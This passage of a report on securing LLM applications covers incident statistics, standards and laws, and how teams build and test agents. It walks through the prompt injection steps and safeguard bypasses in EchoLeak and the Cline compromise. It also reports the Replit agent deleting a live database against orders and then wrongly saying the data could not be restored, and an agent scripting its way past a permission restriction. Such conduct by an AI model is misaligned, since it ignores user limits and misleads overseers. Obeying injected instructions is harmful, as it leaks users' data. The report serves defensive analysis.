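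In the other study, *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected about 2.2 million developer discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face. Only about 1% contained an explicit security keyword, so they trained a small language model to recognise security discussions without one, and identified 312,868 in total. They then coded a sample of 753 by hand, after discarding the 116 false positives they found.

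| Where the problem lay | Times coded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 62% |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 22% |
| Model | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

About 84% of the problems were in ordinary software and its suppliers. However, the researchers define security broadly, as adversarial or accidental conditions that undermine confidentiality, integrity or availability. Their largest group, with 325 cases, consists of incompatible files, drivers and frameworks that cause crashes, which many security teams would call bugs rather than security problems. Without that group, about 80% of the remaining problems are still in software and its suppliers.

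Problems with models and data were rarer, but developers also had fewer solutions for them. Nguyen and colleagues counted 33 solutions for models and six for data, compared with 658 for software and suppliers. Developers mostly worked around a model's weaknesses by changing prompts or adding filters.

For the email assistant, these figures justify updating libraries and checking downloaded files before adding more unusual protections. They are weaker evidence about the finished product, because neither study covers commercial services whose code and fault reports are private, and Nguyen and colleagues selected their projects in January 2025, when far fewer applications let a model act on its own.

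### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect", meaning that many people attack but good defences keep the number of successes down. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) quotes OWASP's document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

This explanation could well be true of some products. The email-reading assistant that survived 6,000 public attempts to extract a secret would have added nothing to a database of incidents. But a low count alone can't support the explanation, because OWASP would surely have taken a high count as evidence for ranking prompt injection first too. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's remark to ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models learn to detect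 them. If so, the defences preventing incidents must be mostly outside the model.

The count could also be low for several other reasons. One is that people don't report successful attacks. If an injected email makes the assistant send out a customer's details, the message leaves from an employee's account through the normal mail system, and the company may never notice. A vendor that runs the product on its own servers can fix the flaw without telling anyone.

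Another possible explanation is that the flaws never receive an identifier. Vulnerability databases are organised around CVE numbers, which identify publicly known flaws in particular products. Nguyen and colleagues could link only 320 of their 312,868 discussions to a CVE, about one in a thousand, though many of the discussions concerned crashes or settings that would never qualify. Missing CVEs affect every kind of flaw, so they would explain prompt injection's position only if prompt injections are less likely than other flaws to get a number. They may be, because a CVE usually describes a defect that a vendor can fix, and prompt injection has no complete fix.

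The evidence for misclassification is stronger. Shifat and colleagues also sampled 100 advisories from a public vulnerability database, where prompt injection ranked third with 18. That count is compatible with a true share of about 12% to 27%, which is far from negligible. Of those 18 advisories, 13 were also labeled as excessive agency or improper output handling. If OWASP's classifiers gave each record a single label, most such cases could have been counted under another risk.

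The comparison shows that prompt injection's position can change a great deal depending on how people read and label the records. It doesn't refute the defense effect, because commercial teams may defend their products better than volunteers do, and OWASP's mixture of sources differs from GitHub's advisories.

It is also possible that attackers seldom bother, because stolen passwords and unpatched libraries are easier to use. Better data could separate these explanations:

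| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Production logs with many attempts and few successes, and more successes where defences are weak |
| People don't report successes | Far more cases in private files, such as those of incident investigators and insurers |
| Flaws get no identifier | Repairs for prompt injection in vendors' release notes, with no matching CVE |
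| Classifiers file cases under other risks | A higher count after people reread a random sample and allow several labels |
| Attackers rarely try | Few attempts even against undefended decoy applications |

OWASP could do the rereading with records it already holds. The first test matters most to a product team because it would show which defences are keeping the count low. Until someone runs it, Invicti's statement that low counts "mean the defenses are working" goes further than the evidence. The low count should reassure a team that has done nothing about prompt injection only if the last explanation is correct.

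### When the model is simply wrong

The gap over misinformation is probably largely due to the mix of sources. Wrong answers rarely fit in a vulnerability database because no line of code is at fault. Shifat and colleagues found no such cases in their sample, though they acknowledge that this may reflect how people report. A database of AI harms contains many wrong answers. Misinformation's rank in the combined record therefore depends on how many records came from each kind of database, so separate counts for each source would be more informative than the total.

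Practitioners may also have had attacks in mind when they answered. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) suggests that people in security are used to thinking about attackers, while the incident record includes failures with "no attacker in them at all". That explanation is plausible. Mend.io, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, also calls these failures the most expensive, but OWASP's data measure only frequency and can't support that claim.

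OWASP argues that misinformation should be taken more seriously now that a model's output can trigger tool calls, because a wrong answer can then lead to a wrong action. Invicti gives the example of a developer's assistant that reports a critical vulnerability that doesn't exist and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours investigating it. If the same assistant had permission to change production systems, it might "repair" something that was working.

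Whether this is a security failure depends on the definition. Lin and colleagues would exclude it because they reserve security for intentional attacks, while Nguyen and colleagues include accidents that damage integrity or availability. A more practical question for a product team is whether a permission or a check outside the model could have prevented the harm. If the email assistant gives Maria Lopez the wrong delivery date, a permission is little help, and the team has to improve the answers. But a spending limit or an approval step would stop the assistant from granting her a refund that nobody approved, whether the cause was a mistake or a hostile email.

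By that test, many of the failures OWASP warns about belong with the security team, because it owns the controls that would prevent them. A wrong answer that only misinforms a reader usually falls outside the team's responsibility. Putting both in one category makes it larger and leaves a team less sure what to do about it.

### Three incidents, step by step

**EchoLeak (2025).** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and the employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and place it in the model's context next to internal documents. The model would then put information from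 those documents into the web address of an image. The application loaded the image automatically, and the request for it carried the information to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences at several of these steps, and the researchers got past each one. A classifier looked for injected instructions, but the researchers worded the email as if it were addressed to a person. Copilot removed links to outside sites but missed one way of formatting them. Another rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers.

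In EchoLeak, the model followed a stranger's instructions, but the data leaked because the application loaded a URL that the model had written. This is improper output handling, which OWASP now ranks as the tenth risk. EchoLeak's CVE entry calls it "AI command injection", so a search of the CVE database for "prompt injection" could miss it.

**The Replit deletion.** Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who was publicly documenting an experiment with the agent, told it to make no further changes without permission. It nevertheless ran commands that erased his application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

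Authorisation failed in this case. Lemkin's ban on changes was only an instruction to the model, and the agent kept its access to the live database. A filter for prompt injection would have found nothing, because no outsider had written anything in the context. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The deletion was a case of excessive agency. The false statement about restoring the data was misinformation, and could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. The case would fit much better in a database of AI harms than in one of software vulnerabilities.

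**The Cline release (2026).** Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers had set up a model to sort the problem reports that the public filed on GitHub, and they inserted each report's title directly into the model's prompt. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that a title could make the model run commands on the machine that processed the reports. This machine shared a store of temporary files with the system that published new versions of Cline. An attacker could plant files there and, when the publishing system used them, steal the credentials for releasing software under Cline's name.

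Cline quickly removed the sorting model but did not replace all the exposed credentials. About a week later, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of software packages. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got a separate AI agent they hadn't asked for. Developers downloaded the unauthorised version about 4,000 times.

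The attack began with prompt injection, but the model could do serious damage only because it could run commands, which it didn't need to do to sort problem reports. The shared files and the still-valid credential were conventional mistakes, and correcting either would have kept the unauthorised version off npm. Someone who knew only about the stolen credential would classify the incident as a supply chain failure.

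## What do standards and laws require?

Ordinary precautions would have kept the unauthorised version of Cline off npm, but few rules required its developers to take them. Most published requirements for LLM applications are voluntary, and the ones best suited to an email assistant are unfinished. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is binding, but it covers only uses the law classifies as high-risk.

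### NIST's control overlays

SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of general security controls. Each control describes a safeguard in general terms, such as least privilege (AC-06). Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to their systems, and contracts require many of their suppliers to meet it too. Because the catalogue covers every kind of computer system, NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

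An overlay adapts those controls to one technology. It selects the relevant controls, rewords them where necessary, adds advice, and fills in some of the values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST offers its AI overlays as a starting point, and no organisation has to use them.

The project, which NIST renamed in October 2026, has five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. NIST plans to cover them in an overview and four further volumes, in this order:

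| Planned volume | Subject | Relevance to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | Overview and method | Background |
| 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Little |
| 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | High |
| 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Mostly for the model's maker |
| 8605D | Single agents and multi-agent systems | High, because the assistant sends mail |

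The schedule has slipped. In August 2025 NIST hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for predictive AI (systems that forecast or classify). In that outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first two drafts to April–June 2026. The project page, last updated on 20 October, still listed nothing newer than the outline. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and the volume that a team building an agent needs is scheduled last.

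The outline shows how detailed an overlay will be. It assumes that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, then works through 11 sample controls, six of which are not in that baseline. Each entry gives when in the system's life the control applies, the advice specific to AI and the attacks it addresses. The entry for least privilege extends the rule to AI agents and suggests giving each service that runs a model its own identity. A team that followed it would give the email assistant its own restricted account instead of the employee's login.

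NIST names about 50 further controls that it might include. Some of them, such as enforcing access rules and filtering output, would suit an LLM application. Another restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, which wouldn't work for an assistant that has to read mail from strangers. So a team can't simply use the predictive overlay while it waits for the generative one.

### The Cyber AI Profile and work on agents

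NIST is also drafting the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework describes outcomes an organisation should achieve and leaves the choice of controls to the organisation. The profile covers both risks to AI systems and the use of AI to improve security, two of the meanings of "secure AI" that people often confuse. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* mentions customer service among the examples in the part on securing AI systems, so the email assistant is within the profile's scope.

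The text is only a preliminary draft, from December 2025. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish an initial public draft later in the year, but the preliminary version still appears to be the latest. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity* points out that regulators and plaintiffs could come to treat a non-binding profile as a de facto benchmark. That is plausible, because a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care needs something to compare its conduct with. But a preliminary draft is a weak basis for comparison, and a company could fairly argue that the text might change.

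NIST began its work on agents in January 2026, when its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) to gather evidence on how to secure them. A month later, NIST set out its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), a programme of voluntary guidelines, open protocols and research into agent identity.

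*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a separate summary of the responses by the Technology Policy Institute, reports that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Large companies that have already paid to comply with those frameworks have an obvious reason to prefer them, but small teams also benefit from having fewer documents to read.

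According to the same summary, the filings describe indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and defences inside the model as insufficient. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others wanted at least one deterministic safeguard, a check by ordinary code that gives the same result for the same input. If NIST adopted that view, the limit on `look_up_customer` would become part of the minimum expected of an email assistant, and a well-written prompt alone would not be enough.

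NIST has so far produced groundwork for such a rule. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST, 2026), a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations that focuses on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The draft gives writers of later standards a common vocabulary but doesn't set requirements for teams to comply with. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series of posts on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.

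How to divide responsibility between a model's maker and the team that builds on it also remains unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that make the most capable models, suggests that model developers keep working to make models resist prompt injection, while deployers isolate agents, restrict their access and monitor them. This division matches what each can control, but it also suits the Forum's members because it leaves their customers much of the work of containing a model that an injection has fooled.

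### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their life. Companies that break the Act's rules for high-risk systems face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring people's creditworthiness and marking exams. An assistant that answers questions about deliveries would normally fall outside this category, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

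If the same team instead uses a rented model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool under its own name, the team is the system's provider and has to meet Article 15 itself. The maker of a general-purpose model has separate duties, including giving companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Using a secure model doesn't fulfill the team's duty, because the duty applies to the whole system, including the tools and data the team connected to the model.

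The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI inside products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying both dates in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In spring 2026, the European Parliament and the member states settled on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. The December 2027 date gives a team with a recruitment tool about a year from now to prepare.

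The delay is largely due to missing standards. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirement that the standard covers, so it doesn't have to argue over a word like "appropriate". CEN and CENELEC, the bodies responsible, missed their first deadline of April 2025. That October they adopted exceptional measures to publish the main AI standards by the end of 2026. The draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15, prEN 18282, will create this presumption only once it is finished and the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Until then, following the draft may be sensible preparation but gives no legal protection.

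### The UK code and the ETSI standard

Britain has a voluntary code instead of a law. The government published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. The code uses "shall" for what a company must do to claim compliance and "should" for recommendations. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, announced in January 2026.

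The British approach is more useful than Article 15 to the team with the email assistant because it covers AI systems at every level of risk. It also assigns tasks to roles. A "developer" creates or adapts a model or system, and a "system operator" deploys one in an organisation. A company that rents a model and builds an assistant for its own staff will probably be both. Among other things, the company must give the assistant only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented model or component.

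The ETSI document is complete, unlike most of NIST's work. But a European Standard isn't automatically a harmonised one. A recruitment company that follows EN 304 223 has useful evidence for an auditor, but that doesn't entitle it to a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

### Industry frameworks and what they leave out

The most detailed list of controls comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and maps them to other standards. It lists who is responsible for each objective: the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that builds the application, or others in the supply chain. The team behind the email assistant can use it to decide which controls to implement itself and which to request from its supplier. The matrix is voluntary, but a large customer can make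 it binding in practice by putting the accompanying questionnaire into a contract.

OWASP's newest contribution, the Agent Control Standard, covers agents' actions. OWASP (2026) announced in September 2026 that it had received the standard as a donation, and presented it as a way to extend its guidance "toward practical runtime enforcement". For the email assistant, runtime enforcement would mean that ordinary code checks each call to `send_email` against a rule before running it. Many of the filings to NIST recommended something similar. The standard is voluntary, and some of its early supporters sell agent security products. One of them, WitnessAI, became a sponsor of the OWASP project at the same time.

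OWASP also released a crosswalk that maps its guidance to other security and compliance frameworks. A team that has already documented access controls for an auditor can use a crosswalk to find which requirements in other frameworks the same work covers. A crosswalk only matches entries in one document to entries in another, so it doesn't show whether those controls would stop an attack.

Chang and colleagues compared the existing frameworks, including ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, when they introduced Cisco's own framework in December 2025. They rated each framework on seven dimensions: harmful content, AI security, the whole life cycle, systems with several agents or tools, media other than text, the supply chain, and "unified integration" of all these.

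| Framework | Fully covered | Partly covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AI security | Life cycle, supply chain | Harmful content, agents and tools, other media, unified integration |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Life cycle | The other six | Nothing |
| OWASP | AI security | Life cycle, agents and tools, supply chain | Harmful content, other media, unified integration |
| AI laboratories' guidelines | Nothing | All but unified integration | Unified integration |
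| Cisco | All seven | Nothing | Nothing |

Cisco was promoting its framework and gave it the only perfect score. The scoring dimensions also closely follow the framework's design principles, so a document with a different purpose was bound to score lower. For example, "unified integration" rewards a framework for covering security and harmful content together. NVIDIA deliberately keeps the two separate, so it would lose marks for a choice that many security engineers prefer.

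Some of the reasons Chang and colleagues give are more useful than the scores. They note that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and prescribes no controls, and that OWASP's lists are hard to turn into specific mitigations. The laboratories' guidelines often fit their own products, and outsiders can't check much of the method behind them. The table doesn't show whether following any of the five, including Cisco's, makes a product harder to attack. It is also a year old, and NIST's November draft now gives agents much more attention.

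### Resistance to prompt injection in three documents

The differences between these documents are easier to see in a single requirement. A team that uses all of them has to work out what each one requires when a stranger's email contains instructions for the LLM.

| Document | Words that cover the attack | What the team must do | How much is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | Take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks | Whatever is "appropriate" to the circumstances and risks |
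| UK code | "adversarial AI attacks" | Design the system to withstand them, and limit its permissions | The team's own assessment of risk |
| NIST outline for predictive AI | "system level commands" | Screen incoming data for commands | Metrics and thresholds that the organisation sets |

All three treat hostile input as something a team must plan for, though none of these passages uses the term "prompt injection". They also agree that security work continues after release, but they differ on what counts as an attack. Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That description fits the author of the invoice email well, but an employee who jailbreaks the assistant much less clearly, because the employee is authorised to use it. The UK code's broader wording covers both.

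They differ more seriously over the remedy. NIST advises checking that submitted data contains no system commands, much as security tools identify SQL injection. This is reasonable for a conventional predictive model, where the danger may be code hidden in a data file, but it would be poor advice for an LLM, for the reasons David C gave when he warned against the same comparison a month earlier. One of the two use cases in NIST's outline is a system that screens CVs from the public, as in David C's example. If a company replaces its predictive model with an LLM and keeps NIST's check, an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV may pass through. NIST could prevent the misunderstanding by dropping the comparison from the volume on generative AI.

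Read literally, the British code's duty to design a system to withstand attacks is broken by the first prompt injection that works, yet David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. The code makes more sense if "withstand" describes the whole system, so that an assistant that obeys a hostile email but can't reach any other customer's record has withstood the attack. Article 15 avoids this problem by counting detection and response among the possible measures. It is more lenient on paper than the British code, although only Article 15 is backed by fines.

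None of the three sets a pass mark. Suppose the team tests its assistant with 1,000 hostile emails and five of them make it send out data, an attack success rate of 0.5%. A lawyer couldn't tell from the text of Article 15 whether that is appropriate, and an auditor applying the UK code couldn't tell whether the system withstood the attacks. Under NIST's outline, models should not go into use until they meet "organization-defined quality metrics", so the result depends on the limit the team chooses. The same assistant would pass if the team set a limit of 1% but fail if a more careful team set it at 0.1%. Singhal's objection to frontier safety frameworks, that the developer sets the standard it then meets, applies here too.

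The absence of a number is partly justified. The rate would change if a better attacker wrote the emails, and one leaked medical record may matter more than five leaked delivery dates. A legal limit of 0.5% could therefore reward teams for testing with easy attacks. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. That is a reason not to treat any single test as permanent proof of security, but standards should still specify how to test and what results to disclose. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions for use, but there is no equivalent duty to declare how often attacks succeed.

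### Consumer-protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has begun to question AI companies without waiting for a standard. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

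The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it needs no new AI law. A practice is deceptive if a company misleads customers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The agency has long applied both ideas to data security. In 2015, in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, a federal appeals court confirmed that poor security can be an unfair practice.

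The FTC's power fills part of the gap because it covers ordinary products, including an email assistant that is far from high-risk in the European sense, and companies can face consequences for advertising a product as "secure". But an investigation isn't a finding that anyone broke the law, and these investigations concern companies that make models, so they establish little about the duties of a team that pays to use one. The FTC also usually acts after something has gone wrong, whereas a product team needs to know its obligations before release.

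The FTC also can't easily set the missing pass mark through its orders. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required a reasonable security programme without saying specifically enough what the company had to do. An order about prompt injection would face the same problem, and the standards that might have supplied the details are still in draft. The FTC can more easily compare a company's claims with its conduct. If a company advertises that its assistant never discloses one customer's data to another, and its own tests show five leaks in 1,000 attempts, the agency can call the claim deceptive without deciding what rate would have been acceptable.

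## How do teams building LLM features approach security?

Most of the available evidence on how product teams approach security comes from people describing their own work to researchers. Few of those researchers asked mainly about security.

The descriptions suggest that teams commonly choose a model, then write a prompt, add checks, connect tools, launch the product and monitor it, returning to earlier steps when something fails. They address security most clearly when connecting tools, often as a by-product of trying to make the product reliable.

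### What researchers saw and what people told them

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" includes fairness, transparency, privacy, security and safety. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers call practice around generative AI "substantially under-studied". They consider it unclear whether the older findings apply to products that combine models and data from several companies.

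Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them about it. An interview can reveal why a team skipped a test, but interviews are a poor way to count how many teams skip tests, because people forget things and may not want to admit carelessness. Companies also have good reasons to keep their weaknesses private. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) interviewed 22 people, including students, who attack language models to find their flaws. It used interviews partly because companies often keep this work confidential.

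Two studies look most directly at the teams that build agents. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip questions, so some percentages are based on as few as 22 answers. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, which write and repair code, between February and May 2026. They then surveyed 80 more.

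Both studies recruited participants partly through the researchers' own contacts, and 15 of Lyu and colleagues' 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. A small company with an email assistant may well do less about security than the participants describe. Neither research team attacked the products or checked that the reported controls existed. Pan and colleagues are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which would be much better evidence.

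### Choosing a model

In Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, teams mostly chose a model by testing the most powerful ones they could get and picking the one that did the job best. Seventeen of the teams used a closed model from a commercial provider. The few that used open models did so because of cost or because regulations stopped them from sharing sensitive data. Pan and colleagues don't list resistance to prompt injection among the reasons for choosing a model.

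Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, looked at this step more closely. They studied people who build software on models that someone else trained, through 16 usable interviews and a survey of 86 practitioners, and compared the answers with 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. They concluded that developers are highly aware of possible failures but often do too little about them while preparing a project and selecting a model. The interviews show the pattern:

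| Practice | Interviewees who mentioned it, of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reading about the model's risks and robustness | 5 |
| Examining the data behind the model | 3 |
| Working out which users and information are sensitive | 3 |
| Relying on the supplier to prevent failures | 8 |
| Security measures such as encryption and local storage | 9 |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 7 |
| Testing for failures | 14 |
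| Monitoring inputs and outputs after launch | 7 |

The finding about early neglect depends on these few interviews. Gao and colleagues surveyed people only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, so they didn't ask the 86 respondents whether they read about a model before using it. Some interviewees may also have done this without mentioning it. But the interviewers asked specifically about model selection, so the neglect is probably real.

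The survey may also overstate how aware teams are of malicious use. In it, 87% of respondents rated malicious use of their software as a very or extremely important concern, but only five of the 16 interviewees, who had to think of concerns themselves, brought it up. People can agree that an attack would matter when a questionnaire prompts them, without having considered who might attack their own product.

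Some developers leave the question to the supplier. One said of models from a well-known company, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Others were more careful. One checked the scripts that load a model for malicious code and preferred a file format that makes hidden code less likely. Gao and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, where developers can download and inspect models. The team behind the email assistant rents its model, so it can't examine the files and has to rely more on the provider's documents and its own tests.

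Poor documentation and a shortage of staff scored highest in Gao and colleagues' list of obstacles, each averaging 4.26 out of 5. Respondents also agreed that models are hard to interpret, benchmarks are missing and policies are unclear. One interviewee's company banned any "untrusted third-party library" without defining the term, so the team had to decide for itself what to trust. The ranking of obstacles means little, because respondents agreed with nearly all of them and even the lowest scored 3.72.

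### Writing the prompt and adding checks

Once a team has a model, it usually starts with the prompt. Lyu and colleagues describe a "cheapest-first" strategy in which teams try prompting an existing model before they pay for further training. In Pan and colleagues' survey, people wrote the prompts for 79% of the agents by hand, sometimes with an LLM's help. About half of the agents had prompts shorter than 500 tokens, but some had more than 10,000. According to the interviews, the very long prompts typically belonged to customer-facing agents, because those need many more behavioural rules.

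For some teams, the first security rules are sentences in a prompt. Several of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees now treat these sentences much like code. They store each version alongside the software, review changes and run tests on them. If a developer deletes the line that forbids an email assistant to send customer records to outsiders, security staff can see who removed it and when, but they can't tell from the review whether the model obeyed it.

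Checks on inputs and outputs come next, though fewer than half of Gao and colleagues' interviewees mentioned any. One developer searched the model's output for patterns that look like private information and removed them. Another ran the output through Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content. Both were mainly guarding against bad text. A filter for the email assistant would also need to check whether the recipient should receive a customer's address, since the assistant sometimes has to send it.

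Gao and colleagues' category of "security practices" is also narrower than it sounds. More than 80% of survey respondents said they follow such practices regularly or as a priority, but the examples from interviews include encrypting data, keeping it on the company's own machines and making backups. A team can do all of this and still have an assistant that forwards records to a stranger who requests them by email.

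### Connecting tools

A team that gives a model tools must decide what the model may do. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they currently put quality and correctness before security, and rely on system design for security. One team's agent investigates technical incidents and writes bug reports, but engineers make any changes to the live system. The team also hides the details of its production systems behind a simplified interface, so the agent can request only the operations the interface offers. Other teams let an agent write only inside an isolated environment (a sandbox) and run rule-based checks before its work reaches production.

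One team gives its agent the same permissions as the user it works for. This prevents an employee from using the agent to read files the employee can't open, but it falls short of least privilege because the agent may have more access than its task requires.

Teams also limit how long an agent can work alone. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Teams set these limits mainly for reliability. An approval step added to catch mistakes can also catch an attack, but that depends on what the reviewer sees. An employee who reads only the text of a reply may approve it without noticing that the assistant has changed the recipient.

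Another common precaution is to release an agent to employees first, since errors do less harm there and colleagues can watch for them. Employees were the main users of 52% of the surveyed agents. This is a sensible protection against hostile users but does little about hostile content. Only employees use the email assistant, yet anyone can send it an email. The same was true of Microsoft's Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak. Pan and colleagues report that 69% of agents retrieve confidential data, so an attacker whose injection succeeded would often find something to steal. Some teams handle privacy through contracts that forbid the model provider to train on their data, but these contracts would not stop an agent from emailing the data to someone outside the company.

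Some builders of coding agents told Lyu and colleagues that they were reluctant to add safeguards that might reduce performance, even when they recognised the danger. "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed", one said, explaining that they dealt with problems as they came up. Another builder described an agent in production that had no permission to broadcast messages, but spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. A third said that an agent had started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

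These are single recollections that the researchers did not investigate, so they don't establish how common such incidents are, but they help explain the survey answers that followed. Lyu and colleagues asked builders about enforcing high-risk limits outside the prompt, by intercepting tool calls, restricting access, using sandboxes and requiring human approval. Of those who rated this practice, 80.8% called it effective, the third-highest result among 12 practices.

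That figure measures opinion. The study didn't test the controls, and the question didn't measure how many respondents had installed them. A team may believe a control works and still leave it out because it slows the agent down, which is roughly what the interviewees described.

### Testing before launch

Testing was the most common practice in Gao and colleagues' interviews, but the amount of work involved varied widely. One developer picked some questions at random and looked at the answers. Others combined automatic scores with human review of the worst cases. One developer admitted to building tests for problems that had already appeared, with no way to anticipate the others, which are the ones an attacker will look for.

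In Pan and colleagues' case studies, 15 of 20 teams had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product in use. In the survey, 74% of those who answered the question relied on people to check outputs. Such checks reveal little about attacks unless some of the outputs are replies to hostile emails.

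Large companies may have specialists for this. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team describes attacking more than 100 of the company's products. The team plans each operation using a standard way of describing threats, and it imitates real attacks on the complete product instead of relying on safety benchmarks for the model. For the email assistant, this would mean sending the invoice email and checking whether any customer records leave the company. Microsoft is describing its own work in the paper, and it acknowledges healthy scepticism about how well AI red teaming works.

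*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) describes a quite different approach, based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it. Testing often happened after the product was finished, just before release. A red team that finds a bad answer at that point can ask for a new filter, but if it finds that the assistant shouldn't have `send_email` at all, the company has to redesign the product days before launch or accept the risk.

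More than half of the people doing the red teaming had under a year's experience. Three also worked as engineers and one as a product manager. The same people often did both the attacking and the defending, which can speed up repairs but also means that someone may be testing a defence they built. Eleven of the 15 red teamers asked about automated tools had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available.

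Management also influenced what the testers looked for. One interviewee's team discussed only the keywords on a list it had been given. Another interviewee said leaders became furious and ordered the red team to stop its attacks because "They want the blue team [the defenders] to win."

Ren and colleagues recruited people whose work concerned harm to users, so the interviews are largely about offensive or false content. The interviews are better evidence of how companies organise testing than of how often anyone looks for data theft. But other research also describes the problem of late testing. Deng and colleagues found that many papers criticise companies for leaving responsible-AI work until the end of development or even after release.

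### After launch

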